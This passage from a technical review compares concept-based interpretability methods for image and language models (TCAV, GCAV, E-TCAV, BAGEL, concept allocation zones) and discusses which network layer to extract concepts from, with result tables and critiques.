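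which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only the i-th multiplier is free to vary. For a picture with stripes and grass in the toy network, the output is 2·m1 + m2, where m1 and m2 are the multipliers. Stripes then score 0.8 and grass 0.2, while TCAV gives both a score of 1. On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by this measure gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV, although such curves have problems of their own.

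Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, present a method that automatically selects, for each concept, the layer whose activations are most informative and most regular with respect to it. Regularity is essential because informativeness alone would always favour the input. They tested the method on several networks and datasets. It identifies where to read a concept, which may not be where the network uses it. Choosing layers separately also means that if stripes come from one layer and grass from another, the two values don't enter a common head, so the usual tests of completeness no longer apply to the pair.

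In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) probe every layer for every concept, so they don't have to choose a layer. Their tool, BAGEL, averages each probe's predictions over the images of a class and compares this average with how often the concept appears in that class in the dataset. It links the class to the concept if either number passes a threshold, and the link's thickness shows the highest value at any layer. This is a quick way to notice, for example, that snow appears with huskies. But each additional layer is another chance for a link to appear, and since early layers retain most of what is in the picture, a link may reflect only the photographs and not anything the classifier relies on.

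### Merging the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat disagreement between layers as a defect to remove. They learn ordinary concept vectors at each layer and compress them to a common size, using a separate autoencoder for each layer. A small network then maps the compressed vectors for the same concept close together across layers and far from vectors learned on random pictures. A final module merges the concept's vectors into one global vector. The autoencoders convert this back into a vector for each layer, which the analyst can use to compute TCAV scores as usual.

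The table gives the results for the class "zebra". The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across layers.

| Network | Concept | Mean score before | Mean score after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
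| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2 | dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

The spread falls in every row, but this is weak evidence, because the last stage of training minimises the variance of these same scores across layers. A second training term, with a third of the weight, keeps the merged vector close to the originals. If the layers really do represent different versions of a concept, the procedure hides the difference.

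The mean scores are a better test, since the training doesn't fix them directly. He and colleagues count "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras and say that merging stops irrelevant concepts from getting inflated scores. After merging, stripes score much higher than zigzags in GoogLeNet, but the two tie in ResNet50V2, and zigzags still score slightly higher in MobileNetV2.

Merging did make the scores harder to manipulate. He and colleagues altered the example pictures for "dotted" so that, at one layer of GoogLeNet, their activations resembled those for stripes. The ordinary TCAV score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose by 0.29 and the merged score by 0.16. This is an advantage if someone might tamper with the examples, but it doesn't show that the merged scores are correct.

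### The last layer as a proxy

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, propose using the last layer, whose activations go straight into the final weighted sum, to stand in for the few layers before it. If the weights for a class are w, the derivative along a concept vector v is w · v for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of most of their analysis because the score no longer reflects differences between pictures. Aslam and colleagues see the constant derivative as an advantage because one inner product replaces a calculation for every picture in the class. This saved between 13% and 32% of the computing time in their tests.

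The proxy is useful only if earlier layers would give similar scores. To measure this, the researchers subtract the absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores from 1 and average over the concepts. They also replace the usual probe with a simpler vector, the mean activations of the concept's examples minus those of the other examples, which varies less between runs. These are the results for ResNet-50:

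| Block, counted from the end | Faces | Skin lesions | Artificial shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, usual probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Second | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| Third | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| Fourth | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| Fifth | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Across three image networks, agreement with the simpler vector exceeded 0.75 in 45 of 60 combinations of network, layer and dataset. Agreement was perfect in all five tested layers of a language model that detects toxic comments.

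The first row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because ResNet-50 only averages over the locations in the picture between its last block and its last layer. Averaging and subtracting one mean from another are both linear, so the two scores must be identical when they use the same examples. The same is true of Inception, the second network. In DenseNet, the third, the step is not linear, and agreement on the face photographs was only 0.200 at the layer immediately before, but 0.999 one layer further back. This may be because each DenseNet layer appends a few new numbers to those from earlier layers, so its own output is only a small part of what the classifier uses.

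These results largely fit with the contradictions that Nicolson and colleagues found, although the two seem to conflict. On ImageNet, where both groups studied stripes in a ResNet-50, agreement drops at about the same depth. ResNet-50 has three blocks in its final stage. With the usual probe, agreement is high for the last two, lower for the first, and about a half or less before that. If the last layer's score is 1, an agreement of 0.44 means an earlier score of 0.44, close to what random vectors get. Nicolson and colleagues saw an effect of stripes on tigers in the second-to-last block and none earlier.

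Averages can also hide contradictions within the final five layers, where Aslam and colleagues recommend the proxy. If three concepts match perfectly and a fourth is completely reversed, the average agreement is 0.75. The ruler concept reverses in this way between the fifth block and the last block of a network trained on skin lesions. Aslam and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.885 for this network, but their set of clinical concepts doesn't include rulers. An analyst who used the proxy would report that rulers count against malignancy and never see the opposite result.

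Aslam and colleagues attribute much of the variability between layers to the usual probe. This is plausible for skin lesions and artificial shapes, where the simpler vector nearly always raised agreement in ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it lowered agreement in every block but the last, and they recommend going back to the usual probe there. But choosing the probe by how well the layers agree makes that agreement less informative, for much the same reason that GCAV's low spread is less informative.

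The proxy would be more useful if it used the inner product itself instead of its sign, because that would preserve the difference between stripes and grass in the toy network.

### Concepts that form across several layers of a transformer

Researchers who study language models commonly extract a concept from the single layer where it is easiest to read. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that this captures only the peak of a longer process. (The second version of the paper, from August, corrects and withdraws some claims in the first.) Henry runs two contrasting sets of texts through a model, for example texts that do and don't express certainty, and computes their separation at each layer:

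separation = (distance between the two sets' mean activations) / √(average of the total variance within each set)

The curve of separation against depth often has several peaks. Henry cuts it at the low points between them and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. Across 35 language models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, a concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the concept of order in time peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. An analyst who looked only for the highest peak would miss the one at layer 4. Suppressing the concept reduced the separation by 46.5% in the earlier zone and 77.5% in the later one. This suggests that both peaks are real, but the result is about the model's activations, not the text it writes.

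The number of zones depends on the settings. The method accepts a peak that rises above its surroundings by only 0.5% of the maximum separation, and merges peaks if the dip between them is less than 3% of that maximum. It also assigns every layer to a zone for every concept. In GPT-2 XL, a single zone for causation covered all 48 layers. Henry suggests that some of the earliest zones may reflect typical words more than a concept, but a direct check did not confirm this.

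The direction that represents a concept also changes with depth. Transformer layers add their results to a shared running total, so directions from different layers can be compared, unlike in networks whose layers differ in size. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion paper, measures the rotation from one layer to the next as 1 − |u(l) · u(l−1)|, where u(l) is the unit vector between the two sets' means at layer l. Because the direction keeps turning within a zone, the paper takes the "settled" direction at the zone's final layer and uses it as a probe at the next layer, the handoff layer. This rule is more principled than choosing the highest peak, but it depends on where the method draws the zone's boundary.

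Because of the running total, a direction could in principle pass through several layers unchanged, which would make it consistent in Nicolson and colleagues' sense. The rotation suggests that the direction often changes while a concept is forming, so a probe learned at one layer may be wrong a few layers later.

Researchers have not yet been able to tell where to intervene from where a concept forms. Henry predicted that removing a concept would work best in the middle of a zone, but the experiments did not support this. In models that encode a concept redundantly, the layer at which Henry removed it made no difference.

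### What each requirement implies for the layer

The last layer is better for completeness and faithfulness. Any layer contains enough information to recover the output, but Kůr and colleagues' bound was looser at the earlier of their two splits, and SURF works only at the final layer.

Interpretability, however, favours earlier layers. A user who wants to see a police van's wheels, windows and lettering needs a layer that still represents them separately, but a layer that is too early captures only edges and colours.

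The best layer for alignment depends on the concept. A vector for position may be most accurate in an early layer, and a vector for an object in a late one. Probe accuracy can rule out layers, but the better test is to change one property in the picture and check which layer's concept value responds only to that property. For uniqueness, it is better to extract concepts at points where the network processes each neuron separately, because the network itself fixes the axes there. Whether the layer is early or late does not matter for uniqueness.

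Completeness and interpretability are the hardest requirements to satisfy together. One compromise is to explain the predicted class using last-layer concepts, then explain those concepts using visible parts. The errors from the two steps can accumulate. If each step is right for 90% of pictures, the parts may account for the prediction in as few as 80%.
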